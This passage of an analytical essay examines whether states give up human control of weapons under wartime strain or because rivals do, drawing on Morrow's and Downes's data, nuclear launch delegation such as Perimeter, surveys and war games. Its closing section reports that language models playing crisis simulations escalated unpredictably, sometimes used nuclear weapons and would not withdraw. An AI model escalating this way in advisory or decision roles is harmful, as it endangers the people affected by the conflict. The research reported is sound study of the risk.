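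Downes's test does not measure desperation directly. Valentino and colleagues explain that he classed each side's military strategy and its treatment of civilians in yes-or-no terms. A state in a war of attrition need not be losing, and Downes counts a wish to save one's own soldiers as a form of desperation. *Victims of War*, a Wilson Quarterly review that faults him for seeking too few causes, identifies the American bombing of Japan as one of his main cases, though the United States was winning that war. His evidence therefore supports the claim that states under heavy strain will drop even a grave restraint, which is broader than premise 3. A winning army that handed its attacks to machines to spare its crews would fit his theory even if it did not fear defeat.

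In Morrow's data, states that lost their wars complied with the laws of war somewhat less than others, but he found that losing mattered less than either the subject of the rule or the enemy's conduct. This effect is hard to interpret because he classed states by how the war ended. Germany counts as a loser when it sank the *Athenia* in 1939, although it was not losing at the time, because it lost the war in 1945.

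The timing of first violations seems to contradict the idea that states break the rules of war as a desperate last resort. Morrow estimated that the daily chance of a first violation fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its original level within a year. He found only nine cases in which a state's first serious violation came after at least a year of war. In five the fighting was roughly even, and in two the violator had the upper hand. Iraq was losing ground when it used mustard gas against Iran in 1983, but it was not close to defeat. Serbia was clearly losing in 1915 when it marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in winter, where many died. The march was part of a retreat and does not look like a gamble to reverse the course of the war.

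These figures weaken premise 3 less than they seem to. The most ruthless states may break a rule in the first week. The states still in the count are then more careful on average, so the average rate can fall even if each of them becomes more tempted every month. Once any state has broken a rule, a list of first violations also omits later ones, even if a desperate state breaks the rule more often or more seriously. For example, an army that already let some drones attack autonomously would not appear as a late violator if it began doing so over cities as its front collapsed.

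The early violations do suggest a motive other than fear. Morrow examined 17 cases in which a state began serious violations sooner than his model predicted. He judged that in at least 11 of them, breaking the rule favoured that state even if the enemy did the same. One was France's internment of 45,000 enemy civilians at the start of the First World War, when far fewer French people were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Another was Japan's gas attacks in China. These governments resemble the player in the delegation game who delegates whatever the rival does.

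Losing a war and breaking its rules may also have a common cause. An army with poor officers and no food is likely to lose and likely to mistreat its prisoners, whether or not its government is desperate. Chae's *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* similarly argues that in civil conflicts, weak forces have less control over their soldiers and find it harder to choose targets carefully, but strong forces have more power to harm civilians if the government wants to. Breaking the rules can also contribute to defeat, as when Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 helped bring the United States into the war against it.

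*A Particular Difference* (2014) argues that because the laws of war began in Europe, earlier researchers should have asked whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. It repeats the analyses by Downes, Morrow, and Valentino and colleagues with that factor added. If armies decide before a war which enemies deserve the protection of the rules, some of what looks like desperation or retaliation results from that earlier decision.

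### Democracies under strain

Morrow found that democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better. But in *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in a war. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more. Valentino and colleagues found no difference. The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. A country can treat captured soldiers well and still burn cities, and only a country with a large air force, navy or army can kill 50,000 people abroad.

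Downes adds in *Targeting Civilians in War* that the United States could avoid targeting civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because it won quickly against much weaker opponents. Similarly, a democracy that has kept its weapons under human control through several easy wars has not yet shown whether it would do so in a hard one.

### From these rules to human control

These researchers all studied what states did in wars that had already begun, so their results cannot show how a government would behave in peacetime or in a crisis. They also did not record what leaders believed about the enemy, so they could not test whether a false belief is enough to make a state drop a restraint, as premise 1 allows. For wartime, the results give fairly good support to the idea that states seldom keep a useful rule when the enemy does not, and moderate support to the idea that strain makes states break rules.

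A switch to autonomous weapons is harder to see than a bombed town, so states could take longer to react to it than the five days typical in Morrow's data, or they could react before the enemy has made the switch.

The motives for breaking the rules also differ. A state that starves or bombs civilians usually wants to hurt them, whereas an army that stops having a person approve each strike may only want to hit more tanks. Officers who would refuse to starve or bomb civilians might see dropping the approval step as a technical adjustment.

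In Morrow's ranking, states complied best with the rules on gas, because soldiers could not use gas until their commanders supplied it, and worst with those on prisoners and civilians, because anyone with a rifle could break them. Each unauthorised killing also made it harder for the enemy to tell whether the government still meant to obey the rules. A rule requiring human control of drones will resemble the one on gas if only headquarters can unlock their autonomous mode. If operators can turn it on from a menu, some will do so out of fear, against orders, and the enemy may mistake this for a change of policy.

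## Delegated and automated nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of weapons that only headquarters can unlock. In the United States, only the president may order a nuclear attack, but one president gave some of this authority to his commanders in advance. The Soviet Union developed a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. These decisions came from different fears: of losing leaders, losing weapons, or having no time to decide.

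### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. He approved guidelines for other emergencies in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. According to Burr (2001), who published the instructions for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, they covered attacks including missiles fired from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany.

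Eisenhower feared that an attack would cut his commanders off from him. According to the Office of the Historian's heavily redacted *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the instructions to Strategic Air Command were issued because "communications may be disrupted by an attack". A strike on Washington might have left the bombers intact with nobody to send them. The delegated authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or his successor.

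Eisenhower tried to keep the delegation narrow. Burr reports that in June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and that he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. According to the National Security Archive, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as preserving his command allowed. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required him to warn his aircrews that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

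Commanders had the most freedom to act far from civilians. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, explained that they could act without consulting the president only against threats in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to fire. Navies accept automatic guns on warships today for similar reasons, since there is little time to react and few bystanders are nearby.

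Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, though Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. A 1998 Los Angeles Times article, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, cited unnamed sources who said some elements of advance delegation were still in force.

### Launch on warning

A state that plans to launch on warning intends to fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, because it fears that a first strike would destroy the missiles in their silos. The president does not delegate the decision, but must make it quickly, relying on machines for information about a possible attack. America's first early-warning radars for missiles gave fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, and satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. War on the Rocks' *America Needs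 a Dead Hand More than Ever* describes the main technical safeguard, which requires radars to confirm a launch after satellites detect its heat.

Whether a leader should launch depends on how likely the attack is to be real and how much the state would lose by waiting. In an example with invented numbers, starting a nuclear war over a false alarm does a state 100 units of harm, and waiting during a real attack also does 100, because the state loses its means of retaliation. Launching is then the better choice if the attack is more than 50% likely to be real. If the state has submarines that can retaliate even if its silos are destroyed, waiting might do only 5 units of harm, and the state should launch only if it is more than about 95% sure the attack is real.

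By this reasoning the United States could have given up launch on warning decades ago, since the missile submarines it has had at sea since 1960 made it safer to wait. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch on warning. Neither changed the posture. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

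### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand", in case an attack killed its leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* draws on interviews with former Soviet officers, who described a more limited system than the doomsday machine of legend, which destroys the world by itself like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Its sensors would then look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would give launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would launch rockets that flew over Soviet territory and transmitted launch codes to the missile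 silos.

In this account, a machine determines who has authority to fire, but people still decide whether to do so. Some witnesses disagreed, saying that the Soviet Union investigated or even built a dead hand but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said it was in service but were vague about how much of it was automatic. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has since said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but this does not settle how much of it is automatic today.

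According to the former officers, Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, which would have been foolish if its purpose was to frighten the Americans. With Perimeter in place, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. In the earlier example, if Perimeter reduced the harm from waiting from 100 to 25, he would need to be more than 80% sure of an attack before launching, up from 50%. Partial automation may therefore have made a mistaken launch less likely. It also added the danger that an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could meet the system's conditions, leaving the men in the bunker to decide whether to launch.

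The Americans built a more automatic system on a small scale. According to War on the Rocks, early B-52 bombers carried a device that would set off the nuclear bombs on board if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a certain altitude.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The computer assigned the warning its highest confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%. He later described having "a funny feeling in my gut". He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

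Soviet leaders built the satellites because they feared having too little time, and the safeguard was an officer who checked the alarm before it reached them. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to decide, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a war. But a computer instructed to act on alarms of the highest confidence would have acted on this one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also faults the display. A screen that reported the flash the satellites had measured would have encouraged the officer to ask what had caused it.

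Soviet leaders were already frightened that year. The KGB had a computer program called VRYAN, which compared the strength of the two sides and was supposed to tell leaders when they would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results reinforced those fears. When NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in its Able Archer exercise in November, Moscow reportedly put some of its forces on higher readiness. Premise 1 allows for a state acting on a false belief about its rival. But the Soviet leaders falsely believed that the Americans were preparing a first strike, and that belief had nothing to do with whether a person or a machine would order it.

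### Insecure arsenals and risky automation

Horowitz's prediction that states with insecure arsenals will automate more goes back to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which he wrote with Scharre and Velez-Green. The paper's theory covers a state's fear of losing its command system as well as its weapons. Fear of losing weapons alone would not explain why Eisenhower delegated launch authority, since he had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviets.

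Their most striking example is Russia's Poseidon, also called Status-6, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could stop their missiles after an American first strike. Because radio works badly under water, the torpedo would have to navigate on its own. At its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. The two governments might agree to stop fighting during that time, but Russia might be unable to recall it. They found no evidence that the torpedo can choose its own target. Fear led Russia to automate the journey, which is a much smaller step than automating the decision to attack.

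Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they doubt that their early-warning systems would detect a sudden strike. China is investing in AI partly to recognise an attack sooner. The United States, which has a more secure arsenal, has been more cautious about automation. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he very much liked having a "man in the loop". These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the theory was not tested on every nuclear state.

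A state's fear may also rest on a mistake about what AI can do. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017. Each had 15 to 19 participants, specialists in AI and nuclear security, who had to imagine the world of 2040. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could find and track an enemy's hidden missile launchers. Another, which included a prominent expert on making fake data that fools AI, thought the enemy could always deceive such a system. Geist and Lohn concluded that the dispute might matter less than it seems, because a state that believes its rival can find its launchers has reason to take risks whether or not the rival can. They also suggest that a tracking system that almost works could be more dangerous than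 one that works. These are informed opinions about a distant year, and the participants disagreed about how AI would cause instability.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new weapons were shortening the time the president had to decide. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but they quoted an engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and order the launch.

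They considered three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and weapons close enough to Russia and China to put them under the same time pressure. They admitted that AI had failed many times. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the country chose. But they came close to premise 1 when they wrote that Russia and China were "not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans.

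Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a little unfair, since the president would have chosen the responses himself. But Eisenhower also decided in advance, and he left a commander to judge whether the attack was real, whereas in this proposal the machine would make that judgement.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not new. Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon travels underwater and could not reach the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines had threatened Washington for decades, and American submarines would still be able to retaliate. He also doubted that software could cope with a real crisis, when an enemy would feed it false data and destroy its sensors. Lowther and McGiffin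 had mentioned the board game *Go*, but a computer playing *Go* doesn't face this problem because both players can see every stone. He preferred mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in the air, or sealed orders for submarine captains, which also delegate authority in advance, but to a person.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that there is very little data on nuclear war for a machine to learn from, a problem that more engineering effort cannot solve. But it also cites researchers who think AI could make early warning more accurate. O'Brien agrees that AI could help analysts. In 1962, for example, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over.

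Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal five years later with more detail. In manual mode, the system would only speed up detection and remind the president of the response he had chosen. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. Several programs of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they did not. If three programs each mistake one harmless event in 100 for an attack, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in a million harmless events. But if they all make errors on the same events, such as glints of sunlight, the rate is still one in 100. A person settling a disagreement between the programs would also face the shortage of time that the system was supposed to solve.

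The threat might not work either. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare it to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window. A government that automated its launch decision would also lose the freedom to change its mind, but it cannot easily show an enemy how its software is set, so the enemy might not believe it.

### Promises of human control

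Governments have since moved in the opposite direction, at least in their public statements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from July 2026, records similar positions from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

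| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A person always stays "in the loop", both when the president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons and when the forces carry out that decision (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play the decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leaders (2026) |
| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control (November 2025) |
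| United Kingdom | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however the country uses AI (June 2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (August 2022, noted again in 2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

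Pakistan's support is some evidence against Horowitz's view that it might be among the states less willing to make such a commitment, though a statement is easy to make. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not made one. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers their command. The law does not make clear whether officers or machines would carry out the strike, but it reflects the same fear that led to Perimeter.

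Most of these promises would have permitted the superpowers' Cold War launch arrangements, because Eisenhower's commanders and the duty officers in the Soviet bunker were human. The American wording is stricter because it also covers the execution of the president's decision, and it would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin want. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have not agreed on what "human control" or "in the loop" means. The Arms Control Association adds that the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice, and Russia opposes the use of terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements.

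Even if states agreed to limit automated launch, inspection would be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends that states also set their own limits. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such limits, because automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. That worry seems reasonable, but the precedent they cite, the Soviet dead hand, probably left the final decision to people.

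### How far the parallel holds

Nuclear history supports the claim that fear makes states delegate launch authority, but it gives much less support to the claim that they delegate because a rival has. The public did not learn of the American instructions until the early 1980s, the government did not release their text until 2001, and the Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about Perimeter. Each side feared a surprise attack and would have been just as afraid if it had known that the other's leaders approved every launch in person. Similarly, an army that automates its return fire because it expects a sudden attack would fear that attack just as much if people controlled the adversary's weapons.

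Nuclear delegation also stayed partial for reasons that may not apply to drones. Eisenhower could review the wording himself because it covered only one kind of decision, the use of nuclear weapons. An army at war makes thousands of decisions to attack, and no president will review the settings for each. A mistaken nuclear launch could have destroyed the country that made it, while a mistaken drone strike might kill a dozen people and go unreported.

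Survivable forces help in a crisis because they let a leader wait, but they help less in a long war. The army at the river crossing can hide its spare drones from a first strike, but the drones will still lose their radio links when they fly. No nuclear power has yet faced conquest, so nobody knows whether Cold War safeguards would have held in a losing war.

States have been slow to tighten control again after the danger passed. In the 1990s Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other. But according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, either country could reportedly re-aim its whole arsenal in ten seconds, and a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target.

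## Survey experiments and war games

Researchers can use surveys and war games to test whether one side drops a restraint because the other has, by changing the enemy's conduct and keeping everything else the same. Historians can rarely prove this because they cannot rerun a war with a more restrained enemy. Few researchers have run such tests with autonomous weapons. Most have asked people what they think of the weapons in general, or have put players in a crisis where both sides already had them.

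### Opinions in peacetime

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons, without telling them what the weapons might be good for. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) reports that 55% opposed the trend, as did 73% of the respondents serving in the military, though a sample of that size probably included few of them. Carpenter also asked respondents to explain their answers, and wrote in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that most supporters wanted to protect their own side's military assets, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

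Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was in an experiment published in 2016. He put a similar question to 1,043 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Among respondents who received no further information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He gave other respondents reasons to want the weapons, for example that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or thought American troops needed the protection.

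Security dilemma theorists would expect foreign weapons programmes to have this effect. But Horowitz asked about developing weapons, so his result is better evidence about arms races than about dropping a restraint.

Carpenter objected to what Horowitz concluded from the experiment. Campaigners argue that the Martens Clause rules out autonomous weapons. The clause, a principle in the laws of war, says that the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Horowitz thought it too early to say that public conscience ruled the weapons out when opinion could shift so easily. Carpenter replied that he had measured how far people would depart from their conscience when an expert gave them practical reasons to, and that he had not told any respondents that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes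 and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had chosen conditions favourable to the weapons because her survey had already found opposition. If even those conditions had made no difference, the opposition would have looked very strong.

Horowitz's method is better for judging how people behave under pressure, but he left out a condition that also matters, in which respondents have to say whether they would accept weapons they have reason to think unreliable.

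In one experiment on nuclear weapons, avoiding their use meant accepting a lower chance of success. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a laboratory in Syria. In one version, a nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. According to a reader's comment on Duck of Minerva, 39% still preferred the nuclear strike. Nobody had used nuclear weapons against the United States in this scenario, so a weapon's usefulness alone can weaken restraint. An experimenter therefore has to separate the effect of usefulness from that of the enemy's conduct. Restraints can also survive when breaking them seems useful. Carpenter cites research that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even in scenarios that favoured it.

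*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The January 2026 survey asked about six military uses of AI, from giving advice to killing without human control. Support fell as machines took over more of the work, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Hawkish people were more favourable to military AI in general, and in Europe so were people who distrusted Russia.

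People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. These respondents might think AI is too dangerous to leave to rivals, much as the security dilemma implies. But people who believe AI is powerful may simply expect it to do both more good and more harm. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not vary what respondents were told about a rival. A German who fears Russia may also want better surveillance rather than drones that kill without approval.

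Jungherr and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which found that some people oppose lethal autonomy on principle and others because of the consequences they expect. Only the second group has an obvious reason to reconsider when an enemy gains an advantage from autonomous weapons.

### Approval in a losing battle

Morgan and colleagues' own survey comes closest to the situation at the river crossing. They ran it as part of a RAND study for the US Air Force, finished in 2018. They asked Americans on Mechanical Turk whether it would be ethically permissible for their military to use AI in various ways. They kept 1,586 of 2,047 responses after removing the fastest tenth, the slowest tenth and any that looked careless.

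| Use of autonomous weapons | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 17% | 70% |
| A drone swarm that attacks enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning a battle without them | 40% | 36% |
| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning a battle with them | 67% | 13% |

Morgan and colleagues compared support for the missiles with support for autonomous weapons in a losing battle and concluded that people tend to escalate to avoid defeat. That conclusion depends on the comparison they chose. Support was 17% for the missiles but 45% for the drone swarm, slightly more than the 40% in the losing battle. These answers are therefore weak evidence that desperation alone changes people's minds.

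The effect of the enemy's conduct is much clearer, because the wording of the last two questions differed only in whether the enemy was using autonomous weapons. Support for using them in a losing battle was 40% when the enemy was not using them and 67% when it was. If everyone who accepted the weapons in the first case also accepted them in the second, 40% would use them whatever the enemy did, 27% would use them only if the enemy had, and 33% would not endorse them in either case. Women were more reluctant than men in both cases, but the enemy's use of the weapons moved them more, raising their average answer on a five-point scale by 0.88, compared with 0.68 for men.

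Fifty-three percent of the same respondents wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons. Since 67% would accept using them against an enemy who was winning with them, at least 20% must have held both views. Holding both can be consistent, because a player in a stag hunt also prefers that both sides cooperate but will defect if the other side does.

The 27-point rise may have causes other than reciprocity. A respondent who reads that the enemy is winning with autonomous weapons may conclude that the weapons work. Separating this from reciprocity would require asking about an enemy who uses autonomous weapons and is still losing. Respondents may also have imagined machines fighting machines, which they minded less. Support for a swarm that defended soldiers against enemy drones averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for a swarm that attacked people. And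 since each person answered both questions used to measure the rise, some may have noticed the contrast and felt they should change their answer. Randomly assigning each person to only one question would have avoided this.

The survey also does not show that people would accept recklessness. Most respondents (63%) thought that autonomous weapons would be more accurate than humans, so many of those who approved may have imagined an accurate weapon. They were evenly divided on whether the military's testing would make such weapons safe. No question covered a drone whose unsupervised mode was untested. The sample was also whiter, more male, better educated and more Democratic than the country.

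Survey respondents risk nothing by answering, whereas a general who releases autonomous drones may lose a battalion to them. The answers are therefore better evidence of whether voters would punish a government for dropping human control than of whether a government would drop it. When the enemy was winning with autonomous weapons, 13% of respondents objected, which suggests that public opposition would be a weak obstacle. Voters would also have to learn of the change before they could punish it.

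### A simulated war with China

In a war game, players choose actions and then face the other side's response. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game set in a future East Asia, where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. Both sides had autonomous weapons. According to a move-by-move account published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China entrusted many decisions to AI but still had people aboard much of its equipment, while the United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines to the front.

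In RAND's war game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans tried to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much. During exercises around the Senkaku Islands, the Americans and Japanese set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. RAND reports that players changed such settings to signal resolve, the kind of threat Sacks describes.

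China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China attacked their fleets with missiles, the fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American side would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next, but the game ended there.

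RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand the intended message of the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought it safe to sink a ship with nobody aboard. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but that it was "a different game" once people died.

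The early moves in RAND's game fit the finding of Erik Lin-Greenberg's "Wargame of Drones" that retaliation is milder for lost drones than for lost crews, though the game's result seems at first to contradict it. Neither side killed anyone over the cargo ship, and the Americans and Japanese killed people only after losing aircraft as well. Their response to an attack on machines was deadly because the Chinese submarine they attacked had a crew. Taking crews out of danger may calm a crisis only if both sides have done it.

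RAND suggested more generally that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and more likely when those roles are reversed. The game is only weak evidence for this, because the side that relied on AI for its decisions had also set out to dominate its neighbours. The game was played only once, so we can't tell which of the two made that side aggressive, and another group of players might have escalated without any AI.

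No side in the game gave up human control because its enemy had. China relied on AI from the beginning, and the Americans and Japanese set their missile defences to automatic before China's use of AI had alarmed them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that keeping people in charge made the Americans and Japanese passive and let China decide when to escalate, which gives some support to premise 2, that restraint reduces military effectiveness. But when they retreated, they were losing and had just suffered a large missile attack, and their ships might also have retreated if people had ordered a similar attack.

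### A rival with unknown software

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled game from early 2023. CSIS, a Washington research institute, gathered 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security. All of them played Green in a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, Green and Purple. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, which received the same information except about Purple's use of AI. One group knew how much AI Purple had and that the two countries were evenly matched. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

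Purple's moves followed a script that began with a standoff over Orange, an ally of Green. Purple then launched missile strikes on an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. After that, it struck across the region, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

During the standoff, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and the overall severity of their choices did not differ significantly. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options ten times, compared with four times for those who did not know. The players who did not know preferred middling options, which made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% of the other group's. CSIS thinks they were testing an opponent they did not understand.

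The only statistically significant difference between the groups appeared after the widespread strikes. Players who did not know about Purple's AI retaliated harder with conventional weapons, arguing that a heavy blow would make up for what they did not know and persuade Purple to stop. The other players kept to limited strikes. Even then, the two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

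This is roughly what one would expect if hidden settings do little harm while people still have time for diplomacy and more harm once they are fighting. The uninformed group ordered larger attacks, but this is not an example of reciprocal delegation, because the players could not choose how much control to give their own machines. The game also concerned AI throughout a government, including intelligence analysis and planning, and a player might feel differently about a drone that fires by itself.

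CSIS goes further and presents the calm early rounds as evidence against the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. The game could not test that claim, because Purple had AI in both groups. A test would need a third group facing a Purple without AI, which CSIS recommends adding.

With only about 15 players in each group, most real differences would also go undetected. If 30% of one group made a certain choice, about 80% of the other would have to make it for a standard test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The harder retaliation, however, could be a false positive. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and even if none reflected a real difference, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look statistically significant. The players also talked things over within their groups, so one persuasive general could have swayed everyone in a group.

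Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the systems that helped its leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the war and give people a chance to think. CSIS warns that such an attack might instead blind the enemy and set off an automated launch system like Perimeter, which could remove people from the decision.

### The price of keeping people in charge

Other games bear on what a military gives up by keeping people in control. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to pit an American company against a Russian one. The players had robotic combat vehicles, some remotely controlled and some fully autonomous, and the rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming. The remotely controlled vehicles had weaknesses the enemy could easily exploit. Players often used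 robotic vehicles as bait.

This would worry an officer who relies on remote control, and it supports premise 2. But the remotely controlled vehicles also did worse than vehicles with soldiers inside. The weak point was the radio link, so an army could solve the problem by putting a person in the vehicle, although that would put the person at risk. The game's designers also set the effectiveness of jamming in the rules, so the results depend on that assumption and cannot show whether real jamming is as effective.

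Experts in a war game run by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, were more hopeful about one-sided restraint. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the game involved American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines in the Pacific. The resulting study recommended that Washington take the lead on rules to prevent collisions and escalation, and the players favoured this even if China did not agree to them.

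If they are right, being the only side with a rule can be better than having no rule. But a rule that keeps drones from colliding puts a side at little disadvantage in a fight, and it protects the drones of whoever follows it. It resembles the rule on treating wounded enemies, which some of the states in Morrow's data followed when the other side did not. Waiting for an operator's approval while the enemy attacks is a much greater disadvantage.

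### Language models as players

War games with human players are slow and expensive, which is why so many conclusions come from a single session. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play the same crisis hundreds of times while a researcher changes one detail. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five at times escalated unpredictably. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

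In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, set three newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, some open-ended and others with a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games but much more willing to escalate in those with a deadline. None of the three models chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

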